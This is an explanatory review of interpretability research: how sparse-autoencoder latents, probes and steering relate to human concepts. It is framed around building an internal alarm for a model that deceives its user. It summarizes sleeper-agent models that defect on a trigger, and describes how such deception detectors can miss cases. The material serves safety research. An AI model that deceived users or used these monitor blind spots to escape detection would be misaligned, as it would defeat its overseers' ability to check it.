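# How the features found inside AI models relate to human concepts: sums, hierarchies, manifolds and regions

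## What features, concepts and dictionaries are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Each layer of a network turns every piece of input, such as a word or a patch of an image, into a long list of numbers. Researchers try to break these lists into simpler parts that they hope will match things people have names for, such as birds, insults or lies. How well they match is an open question, and the answer affects whether anyone can check a model's behavior by looking inside it.

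Suppose a developer runs a language model as an assistant and wants an alarm that sounds when the model deceives a user. The developer has a *dictionary* for the model, which is a learned set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the model's internal activity. It has 32,000 entries, called *latents*, as many as the dictionary that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned for an image model in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. One latent might respond to French text and another to computer code, but none need correspond to deception, because the procedure that produced the dictionary used no list of human concepts and was designed only to find short, accurate descriptions of the model's activity. Deception could be spread over dozens of latents, or different latents could respond to different kinds of it. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detectors for sabotage and deception, cites recent evidence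 that different forms of deception may have different representations inside a model, or may lie along many directions at once. The developer has to decide what sort of object to look for before building the alarm.

A *concept* is a category or property that people name and use, such as "bird", "harm" or "deception". A *feature* is a property that the model represents, whatever its geometry. Usage varies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, allow for concepts that have no natural human description, and they reserve "feature" for a structure in the model that both predicts a concept and influences how the model expresses it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, distinguish the feature, which belongs to the model, from the latent, which belongs to the dictionary and may or may not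 capture a feature. This distinction matters for the alarm because the developer can look at latents but can only infer features.

### Activations, directions and superposition

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of input. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, the 768 numbers that the image model DINOv2 computes for each patch of a picture give a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Early researchers tried to interpret the numbers one at a time, but they often found that a single number, or neuron, was large for several unrelated things, so researchers turned to *directions*. A direction is an arrow of length one in the space of activations. The dot product, which multiplies an activation and an arrow number by number and adds up the results, measures how far the activation extends along that arrow.

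*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example of a newspaper headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal in the Wimbledon final. The activation for that headline should show that the text is about tennis, mentions Djokovic, mentions Nadal, describes an event in England and reports a decisive victory. If each property has its own direction, the activation is the sum of a few arrows, one for each property that applies, with a length that depends on how strongly it applies. The thousands of properties that do not apply, such as "mentions cats", contribute nothing.

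A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but a model that handles ordinary text or photographs presumably needs to represent many more properties than that. The proposed solution, *superposition*, is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, a measurement along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

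Interference does little harm when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A positive h then indicates f₁, a negative h indicates f₂, and zero indicates neither. This rule fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is zero. If each feature independently appears on 1% of inputs, both appear on one input in 10,000.

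Shi and colleagues show that a reader limited to a linear formula, a constant plus a multiple of h, can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A poor score on a linear test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some piece of information.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, even in networks with as many neurons as features. They also note that dictionaries can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

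### Linear probes and steering

A developer who already has examples of deception can look for it without a dictionary by using a *linear probe*, a classifier that detects a concept from one weighted sum of the activations. The probe computes the score w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and classifies the concept as present when the score passes a threshold. The simplest way to find w is to take the average activation for examples that show the concept and subtract the average for examples that do not.

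Barez and colleagues describe a case where this recipe worked very well. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. They computed a direction from a few contrasting prompts that had nothing to do with the trigger. In one pair, the assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one prompt and no in the other. Scores along this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the result to how far apart the two groups of activations lay, which would make them separable along many directions. The probe's success is therefore only weak evidence that w is the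 direction the model itself uses for "I am about to defect".

Probes show that information is present in an activation, but the model may never use it. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

*Steering* tests whether a model uses a feature by changing an activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Experimenters usually replace the activation x with x + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the push. They have computed a direction for refusal by subtracting the average activation on requests that a model obeys from the average on requests that it refuses. Moving activations along this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses, which is good evidence that the direction influences refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more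 than that. The push may affect several features at once, it may work through a route that the model does not normally use, and a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Both methods need someone to name the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a small network trained to rebuild another model's activations from a few active latents at a time, and most of the dictionaries in current research come from networks of this type. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and produces a code z, which contains one number for each of the c latents:

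z = ReLU(Wx + b)

W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. No entry of z can therefore be negative: a latent is either inactive or active with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c + b′

Here b′ is a constant offset, and each D is an *atom*, the direction in activation space that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts W, D and the constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a very large number of activations:

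loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many latents active, and the number λ sets how strongly. The penalty uses the sum of the latents' strengths because training proceeds by tiny adjustments, and the sum shows which way to adjust. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a tiny adjustment almost never changes that number, so it can't guide training.

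Most designs also fix the length of every atom at one. Otherwise training could halve all the strengths and double the length of all the atoms, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

Some designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents instead. Fel and colleagues did this for DINOv2, using 32,000 latents, of which about eight are active on any one patch. Those eight reproduce more than 88% of the variance in the activations. A monitor that reads only the latents cannot respond to activity that the dictionary leaves out, which accounts for a little under 12% of the variance.

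Researchers usually label a newly trained latent by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. The label may fit badly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with properties that people had marked in images. In one of their examples, a dictionary may divide "striped belly" between a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly region. Neither latent matches the human label well, although together they contain the information needed to identify a striped belly. Klotz and colleagues conclude that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee agreement with human concepts, and that researchers have to measure this agreement separately.

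### An example small enough to do by hand

Take activations with only two numbers and a dictionary of three atoms, spaced evenly around a circle at angles of 120 degrees:

D₁ = (1, 0)
D₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
D₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the model produces the activation x = (1.5, 0.87). Two units of D₁ give (2, 0), one unit of D₂ gives (−0.5, 0.87), and the sum is exactly x. The code is z = (2, 1, 0), so two latents are active and the third is off.

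Other codes give the same activation. The three atoms add up to zero, so adding one unit of each leaves the activation unchanged, and z = (3, 2, 1) also rebuilds x without error. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.3 for (2, 1, 0) and 0.6 for (3, 2, 1), so it favors (2, 1, 0).

The penalty also makes every strength slightly too low, a known defect of this type of SAE that researchers call shrinkage. The code with the lowest loss is (1.9, 0.9, 0), which has a squared error of 0.01 but lowers the penalty to 0.28, for a total loss of 0.29. If λ rises to 1, the lowest-loss code becomes (1, 0, 0), which no longer includes the second latent, even though the activation is the same. The code for an activation therefore depends partly on the λ that the researcher chose.

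This example also shows interference. The dot products of x with the three atoms are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The dot product with D₂ is 0, even though D₂ is one of the two ingredients of x, because the overlap with D₁ exactly cancels its contribution. This is why the encoder has its own weights W instead of reusing the atoms. But the encoder must produce the code in a single pass, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the result can be worse than the code found by a separate search for each activation.

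### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs make sense as a tool if activations really are sums of this kind. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that they are. In the version that Fel and colleagues use, an activation x with d numbers satisfies the hypothesis if it equals a weighted sum of c atoms under three conditions:

- There are many more atoms than dimensions (c ≫ d).
- The atoms are nearly perpendicular. Each has length one, and the dot product of any two different atoms lies between −ε and ε for some small number ε.
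- Few atoms are active at once. At most k of the weights differ from zero, and k is far smaller than c.

Mencattini and colleagues relax the equality to an approximation, which suits real data better. Having more atoms than dimensions forces some atoms to overlap, and the other two conditions limit how much any pair can interfere and how many atoms can interfere at once.

The three atoms in the hand-worked example are far from perpendicular, since any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. No other arrangement of three atoms in a plane does better. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two atoms in a set. For three atoms in two dimensions it is 0.5, but for 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions it falls to about 0.036, an angle of roughly 88 degrees. Large spaces can therefore hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which makes the hypothesis plausible for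 large models.

People use "linear representation hypothesis" for both a weak claim, that some features are directions, and a strong one, that all of them are. In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong claim much more speculative. He warns that finding many linear features is little evidence that all features are linear.

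Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features linearly from being able to read them out linearly. If at most k features are active at once and the method of reading them is nonlinear, the number of dimensions needed for storage grows roughly in proportion to k. According to Shi and colleagues, it grows almost with the square of k if a linear method must work for every combination of features. A model could therefore store its features in a way that satisfies the hypothesis, even if a linear probe reads some of them poorly.

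### Two claims that sound alike

The linear representation hypothesis is about activations, but it is easily confused with a claim about concepts. The *activation claim* is that a model's activations for one input are a sparse sum of features. The *concept claim* is that a human category is a sum of features, so someone can decide whether an input belongs to the category by adding up feature strengths with fixed weights and comparing the total with a threshold.

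The activation claim can be true while the concept claim is false, and lying is an example. To lie is to state something one believes to be false. This is the standard definition, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses it to test honesty in language models. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and has exactly four features: "says yes", "says no", "believes yes" and "believes no". Each activation is exactly the sum of one "says" feature and one "believes" feature, so the activation claim is true. The model can lie in two ways (say yes and believe no, or say no and believe yes) and be honest in two ways.

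Whatever weights the four features are given, the scores of the two lies add up to the sum of the four weights, and so do the scores of the two honest answers. Because the totals are equal, no threshold can have both lies above it and both honest answers below it. No weighted sum of these features can therefore detect lying, even though the features contain all the information needed to detect it.

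In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of reasoning into general conditions. They observe that a direction alone does not pick out a concept, and they treat a concept as a set of examples. Each latent in the type of SAE described above is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can separate a concept from everything else only if no weighted average of the concept's examples equals a weighted average of the other examples. The four-feature model violates this condition because the two lies have the same midpoint as the two honest answers.

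A group of latents that must all be active together can pick out more concepts than a single latent can. It fails only when an example outside the concept is a mixture of examples inside it, or is arbitrarily close to such a mixture. The concept of lying in the four-feature model passes this looser test. "Extreme temperature" would fail it if a model stored temperature along a straight line, because mild weather would fall between freezing and scorching. These results describe what suitable latents could do, but training may not find such latents.

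Real models may not represent lying in such an awkward way. A model might well compute a fifth feature, "what I say differs from what I believe", and a single direction would then be enough. Only experiments can show whether models do this. The concept claim can also be true where the activation claim is false, since a probe needs only a flat boundary between two groups of examples, however the activations are built. Smith says in the discussion of his essay that features could be linear and still very hard for people to understand, or easy to understand but stored in a more complicated format.

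### Four views of how concepts relate to features

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of what the developer should look for. If concepts are weighted sums, several latents together make up the direction for deception, and the alarm adds their strengths. If concepts form a hierarchy, deception is a broad category with narrower ones beneath it. Growing the dictionary may then replace a broad latent with narrow ones (feature splitting) or stop the broad latent from activating on cases that a narrow one covers (feature absorption). If concepts are curved surfaces, a property that varies by degree lies along a smooth shape called a manifold, and many latents each cover one part of it. If concepts are bounded regions, deception is the set of activations close enough to certain extreme, typical points called archetypes.

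Sums, hierarchies, manifolds and regions overlap somewhat. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats a single direction as the simplest case of a manifold.

A wrong choice can produce an alarm that passes its tests and fails later. Suppose the developer sets a threshold on one latent that is active on nearly all of the deceptive test conversations. If a narrower latent activates instead on, say, lies about finished work, the alarm will miss those lies. If the chosen latent covers only one stretch of a curve, the alarm will detect blatant deception and miss the milder kind next to it, or the reverse. A weighted sum of many latents can also fail if the concept is a bounded region, because the sum keeps rising after the activation has left the region. The highest scores may then come from inputs that resemble no real case of deception.

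The developer's checks can go wrong in the same way. The developer might test the chosen latent by steering with it to see whether the model becomes more or less deceptive. Bhalla and colleagues explain that if a latent covers only a patch of a curved surface, pushing along its atom moves the activation off the surface, and this often has a weak or erratic effect on the model's behaviour. A developer who expected the concept to lie along a straight line could then discard a latent that does respond to deception, or trust one that does not.

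## The view that concepts are weighted sums of features

If deception is a weighted sum of latents, the developer has to find a weight for each one. A latent for false statements might get a large positive weight. A latent for fiction might get a negative one, because a novelist who writes false sentences is not deceiving readers. People who hold this view expect most concepts that people care about to be mixtures of several features, rather than every concept having its own latent.

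### History: from word arithmetic to activations

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained a small neural network that gave each word a list of numbers, called a word vector, and found that arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest other word is "queen". The simplest explanation is that each male word differs from its female counterpart by roughly the same vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

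Arora and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to words with several meanings. "Tie" can mean a garment or a drawn game, but it has only one vector. They showed that this vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. They recovered the senses using a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, only a few of which are used for each word.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, applied the same view to the activations inside networks. According to Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, they wanted to be able to list all of a model's features, so that people could be confident the model would never do things like "deliberately deceive". They claimed only that the final step, storing a feature, is linear. How strongly a text expresses sarcasm may be a very complicated function of its words, but once the model has computed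 that strength, it stores it as a length along an arrow.

They gave three reasons to expect this. First, a layer works largely by comparing its input with templates and producing a larger output for a closer match, so it naturally produces a strength along a direction. Second, the next layer also begins with weighted sums, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature is stored as a direction. Third, a network that stores "French" as one direction can apply what it learns about that direction to all French text.

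Elhage and colleagues experimented with tiny networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five in a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

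Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers meant three different things when they called a concept linear:

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", all differ along the same direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
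- **Intervention:** steering along a direction changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Park, Choe and Veitch proved that the three are connected in a model's final layer, where the model scores each possible next word by the dot product of the activation with that word's vector. If all the word pairs for a concept differ along one direction, that direction is also a probe for the concept. In experiments on the language model LLaMA-2, matched pairs lined up with the concept's direction better than random pairs did.

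This method works only for concepts that can be changed by swapping one word for another. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such word pairs. Deception has none either, so these results support the developer's plan only by analogy.

### Why training might produce linear concepts

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Write f(x) for the final activation on a text x, and g(y) for the fixed list of weights that the model holds for token y. The model makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). For any two tokens, it follows that

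log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If the model predicts well, the left-hand side matches the real odds of one token against the other. A model that predicts well must therefore represent certain log-probabilities linearly in its final activation.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, carried this from tokens to concepts. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as topic or language, generate both the text so far and the next token. Under several conditions they prove that

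f(x) ≈ M · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)] + b

M is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant. The list in square brackets has one entry for each possible combination of concept values, and each entry is the log of that combination's probability given the text. If two texts differ in only one yes-or-no concept, and each text makes its concepts nearly certain, their activations differ along a direction associated with that concept. The formula therefore accounts for word arithmetic, steering and linear probes.

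Liu and colleagues assume that the concepts carry everything in the text that helps predict the next token, and that training has brought the model's predictions close to the true probabilities. They also assume that the text and the next token together leave little doubt about the concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a related theorem that requires the text alone to leave almost none. Expecting so little doubt is reasonable for "this text is in French", but much less so for "this speaker is lying", which the deception alarm has to detect, because a lie often reads exactly like an honest mistake. The formula for M also implies that a concept leaves no trace in the final activation if it makes no difference to the next token.

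Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts with matched word pairs, in models from the Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired activations and also trained a linear classifier. Each classifier's weights lined up with its own concept's difference and hardly at all with the others, as the theory predicts. This is a mild test, though, because they trained the classifiers on the same pairs that gave the differences, so some agreement was expected, and unrelated directions in spaces with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

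A second experiment is more directly relevant to the view that concepts are sums. For each of the 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues searched four kinds of SAE for the single latent that correlated best with the probe's estimate of the concept. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every kind, where 1 would be a perfect match. We would expect this if concepts were mixtures of several latents, but poorly trained SAEs could give the same result.

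*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives another explanation for linear concepts, tracing them to the next-token objective and the way training optimizes it. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues summarize, found that models tended to store a relation linearly when the names it connects often appear together in the training text. Models stored the relation between countries and capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives, whose names appear together less often.

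Lee and colleagues review proofs about next-token prediction, all of which apply to the final layer. But in experiments, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and several known non-linear representations come from the final layer. The theory gives a reason to expect linear concepts somewhere in a model, but nobody has yet explained why researchers find them where they do.

### Every linear readout is a sum of latents

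The sum view has one guarantee that needs no theory of training. Suppose a probe scores a concept as w · x, and a dictionary rebuilds the activation x as z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c. (Constants only shift the threshold, so this leaves them out.) Putting the second formula into the first gives

w · x ≈ z₁(w · D₁) + z₂(w · D₂) + … + z_c(w · D_c)

Each bracket is a fixed number, so the probe's score is a weighted sum of latents. The weight of each latent is the dot product of the probe's direction with that latent's atom.

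Fel and colleagues write this for many inputs and many concepts at once. Let A be a table with one activation per row, Z the matching table of codes, D the table of atoms and W a table with one probe direction per row (not the encoder weights, which had the same letter earlier). If A ≈ ZD, then

AWᵀ ≈ Z(DWᵀ)

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The table DWᵀ holds one weight for each latent and each concept. Any concept that a linear probe can read is therefore automatically a weighted sum of latents, up to the dictionary's reconstruction error.

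In this invented example, each activation has two numbers, the dictionary has three latents, and the probe for "bird" is w = (2, −1).

| Latent | Atom | Weight for "bird" | Strength for a sparrow | Strength for an airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| metal | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| wings | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

The sparrow's activation is one unit of the first atom plus two of the third, or (2.2, 1.6). The probe gives it a score of 2 × 2.2 − 1.6 = 2.8. The weighted sum of its latents is the same, 2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8. The airplane scores −0.2 either way, so a threshold of 1 separates the two.

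The sum in this identity can be long, because a latent has a weight of exactly zero only if its atom is perpendicular to the probe, which almost never happens by chance. With the DINOv2 dictionary, only about eight terms contribute on any one image patch, but across all images a concept may involve thousands of latents.

The identity also doesn't make the weights meaningful. The atom for "wings" is 0.6 times the atom for "feathers" plus 0.8 times the atom for "metal". Since "feathers" has a weight of 2 and "metal" has a weight of −1, the weight for "wings" has to be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, whether or not wings have anything to do with birds. In DINOv2, the 768 numbers in a probe determine all 32,000 weights, so most of the weights follow from the others. The identity also holds for any list of numbers w, including a random one.

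The reconstruction error changes a score by w · (x − x̂), where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. A dictionary that misses only 12% of the variance could still miss nearly all of a particular concept if the concept lies mainly in the missing part. Rare or faint concepts are the most likely to be missed, because leaving them out adds little to the training loss.

The identity also doesn't work in reverse, because some sets of weights don't come from any w. A detector that responds to "wings" alone would need the weights (0, 0, 1), but no w gives them, because only a zero w is perpendicular to both of the first two atoms. An SAE's encoder can ignore negative values, so it can compute strengths that no linear probe could read from the activation. A developer who chooses the weights on the latents freely can therefore build detectors that a linear probe cannot match.

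Another dictionary that rebuilt the same activations would break the same probe into a different list of features. Peng and colleagues argue that such dictionaries can vary less than one might think. They prove that if activations are exact sums of at most K well-separated atoms, and the data are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that also describes them exactly must use at least 2K atoms on some input. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. In practice, about 70% of the latents in their dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. This is substantial support for the sum view, although a sizeable minority of latents depend on the dictionary's size.

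### Short sums in image models

Early experiments on whether useful sums are short used image models. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi trained weighted combinations of a network's filters, the units that scan an image for a pattern, to detect concepts that people had labelled in pictures. For most concepts, a combination worked better than the best single filter, and the same filters helped detect many concepts.

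In the same year Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which treats a concept as a direction. To study stripes, they trained a linear probe to separate activations for striped pictures from those for random ones. They then checked whether a small push along the probe's direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the push would raise that score. They repeated the procedure with random sets of pictures in place of the striped ones, and disregarded concepts whose TCAV scores were no different from those of the random sets.

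CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, made it possible to name the features in a sum. Words and images share one space, so a word's vector can serve as a feature. SpLiCE, a method from 2024, describes each image as a sum of a few words from a fixed vocabulary. However, the model may not represent these words as separate things.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They first trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors. They then named each latent by choosing, from 20,000 common English words, the one whose vector was closest in angle to the latent's atom. They trained linear classifiers on the named latents, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. In their example, "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" together lead to the answer "ball pit".

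Rao and colleagues report good accuracy on four image datasets, so short sums of named latents can classify images well. However, the sums are short because of the penalty, and the classifiers are additions to CLIP, so their weights do not describe how CLIP itself recognizes a ball pit. The names also fit some latents better than others. People found more shared meaning in the images that most activated a latent than in those that most activated one of CLIP's own neurons, but they found less when the atom was far from any word in the vocabulary.

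### Sums that include "elsewhere"

Fel and colleagues used the readout identity to find which of DINOv2's 32,000 latents matter for three tasks. For each task, they took a linear readout and ranked the latents by average strength times readout weight. Naming the objects in a picture drew on a wide range of latents. Marking the outlines of objects drew on far fewer, and the top 50 were all active along edges. Estimating distance relied on latents for perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture.

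The 100 most important atoms for each task were more similar to one another than atoms picked at random. As with "wings" in the bird example, similar atoms automatically get similar weights, so a long list of important atoms may contain fewer separate pieces of evidence than it appears to. Fel and colleagues take this clustering as one of several reasons to look beyond sums to the view that concepts are bounded regions.

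For several kinds of animal, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents for object naming was active almost everywhere in the picture except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" latents. They become inactive when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. To check this, the researchers ran the model on 8,000 randomly masked versions of an image and found that the latent's strength depended most on whether the animal was visible, even though the latent was active on other patches.

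The design of DINOv2's classifier may explain this arrangement. The classifier uses the average of all the patches and one summary vector, so evidence on a patch of grass counts as much as evidence on an ear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture has 256 patches and a rabbit covers 64 of them. If rabbit parts add 3 to the score on each of those 64 patches, and the Elsewhere latent adds 1 on each of the other 192, each source contributes 192 in total. Half of the evidence for "rabbit" comes from patches with no rabbit in them, and that half would remain if something hid part of the animal.

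"Rabbit" is still a weighted sum, since the Elsewhere latent is one more term with a fixed weight. But not every term in the sum describes a part of a rabbit. Ears and fur are parts of a rabbit, while "there is a rabbit, but not on this patch" describes the whole picture. The model can only compute this term after it has found signs of the rabbit, so a definition of "rabbit" that included it would be circular, although the sum still works for calculating a score.

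This could easily mislead someone who labels latents by where they are active. They might call the Elsewhere latent "grass" and conclude that the classifier mistakes lawns for rabbits. In the 2026 version of the study, Fel and colleagues interpret the latent more cautiously. They say the masking result suggests a causal effect, and allow that the latent may simply carry evidence about the animal to other parts of the image without expressing a negation. Either way, where a latent is active doesn't reliably show what activated it.

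### Is linear readability too easy?

Critics object that almost anything is linearly readable in a large enough space. Suppose someone sorts 500 photographs into two groups by flipping a coin. If the model represents each photograph as a point in 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the groups perfectly unless the points have some special arrangement. The readout identity then lets us write that boundary as a weighted sum of latents for "the coin came up heads".

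Testing the probe on new photographs would rule out this case, because the probe would do no better than chance. Probes for natural concepts can fail too. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, probes that tried to read whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were right 99% of the time. A piece's color depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, the same kind of combination that made lying unreadable in the four-feature model. Linear readability is therefore a real finding, but it depends heavily on choosing the concept that the model uses.

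Some of the geometric evidence is weak. Park and colleagues reported that directions for independent concepts, such as gender and language, were perpendicular under a suitable way of measuring angles. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. Lee and colleagues add that the rescaling involved can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular.

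The more serious worry is that the model may not use the information a probe can read. Steering experiments provide the best evidence against this. Park and colleagues added their male-to-female direction to the activation for "Long live the", and the model's top prediction for the next word changed from "king" to "queen". Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello model's activations to change the owner of a piece, and its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Templeton and colleagues (2024) increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began mentioning the bridge in its answers. We would not expect such specific effects from an arbitrary direction that happened to separate some examples.

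A steering test has to use the direction along which the model stores a feature, which may differ from the direction a probe uses to read it, a distinction drawn by Garg and colleagues. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe that reads "cat" without interference is (1, −0.75), because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. The probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). Adding the storage direction (1, 0) to an activation raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the "cat" probe instead raises "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers "happy" by about 0.94. A developer who steers with a probe for deception could similarly disturb other features and wrongly attribute the effects to the concept of deception.

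Successful steering also only partly supports the view that concepts are weighted sums of features. The Golden Gate Bridge result involves a single latent and the "queen" result a single direction, so neither tests whether a broad concept such as deception is a sum of particular features, each with its own effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues recommend stating each claim for one model, one layer, one concept and one set of data, and specifying whether it means that the concept can be read from the model's activations or that the model uses it. By that standard, the evidence is strong for gender in the final layer of LLaMA-2 and for piece ownership in the Othello model, but the developer would have to test deception separately.

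## The view that concepts form a hierarchy

In a sum of features, each feature is a separate item, but many concepts imply others. Every bird is an animal, so a text about a bird is also about an animal. On the hierarchy view, a model represents "bird" as whatever all animals share plus something that sets birds apart. If deception works the same way, flattery and false reports of finished work share a component, and the developer's alarm could check for that component instead of for each kind of deception separately.

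### Children as refinements of their parents

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) examines what a hierarchy should look like in a model's final layer. It starts from the idea that steering towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without favoring mammals over birds. Otherwise the direction would represent a mixture of "animal" and something narrower.

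Adding a direction to an activation changes the log-odds between two words by the dot product of that direction with the difference between the words' vectors. Adding the "animal" direction must not change the log-odds between "dog" and "eagle", so both words' vectors must extend equally far along it. The same is true of every other animal word. This shared distance gives the direction a natural length, which makes it possible to add and subtract concepts.

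Park and colleagues prove that a parent's vector is then perpendicular to the difference between a child and the parent, and also to the difference between two children. Here is an example with invented numbers:

animal = (3, 0, 0, 0)
mammal = (3, 2, 0, 0)
bird = (3, 0, 2, 0)
fish = (3, 0, 0, 2)

Bird minus animal is (0, 0, 2, 0), and bird minus mammal is (0, −2, 2, 0). Both have a dot product of zero with animal, so both are perpendicular to it. The three children are the corners of a triangle perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Four children would form a tetrahedron, and shapes of this kind are called simplices. A narrower concept such as "owl" adds one more perpendicular piece to "bird".

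Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird have similar vectors because both include the vector for their parent, animal. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For mammal and bird it is 9/13, or about 0.69. A dictionary with one atom each for animal, mammal and bird would therefore break the condition that atoms be nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues suggest using "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead, which meet the condition.

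### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Google's language model Gemma-2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. In the noun hierarchy, the held-out words extended about as far along the vector as the theory predicts, while random words hardly extended along it. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, making each category an arbitrary set, the held-out words hardly extended along their category's vector either.

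They also calculated the effect of steering from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 but changed the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by only 0.06. Individual pairs of mammal and reptile words typically shifted by about 1.2 in one direction or the other, but these shifts mostly cancelled out in the average. The calculation uses only the words' vectors, so it does not show what the model would write.

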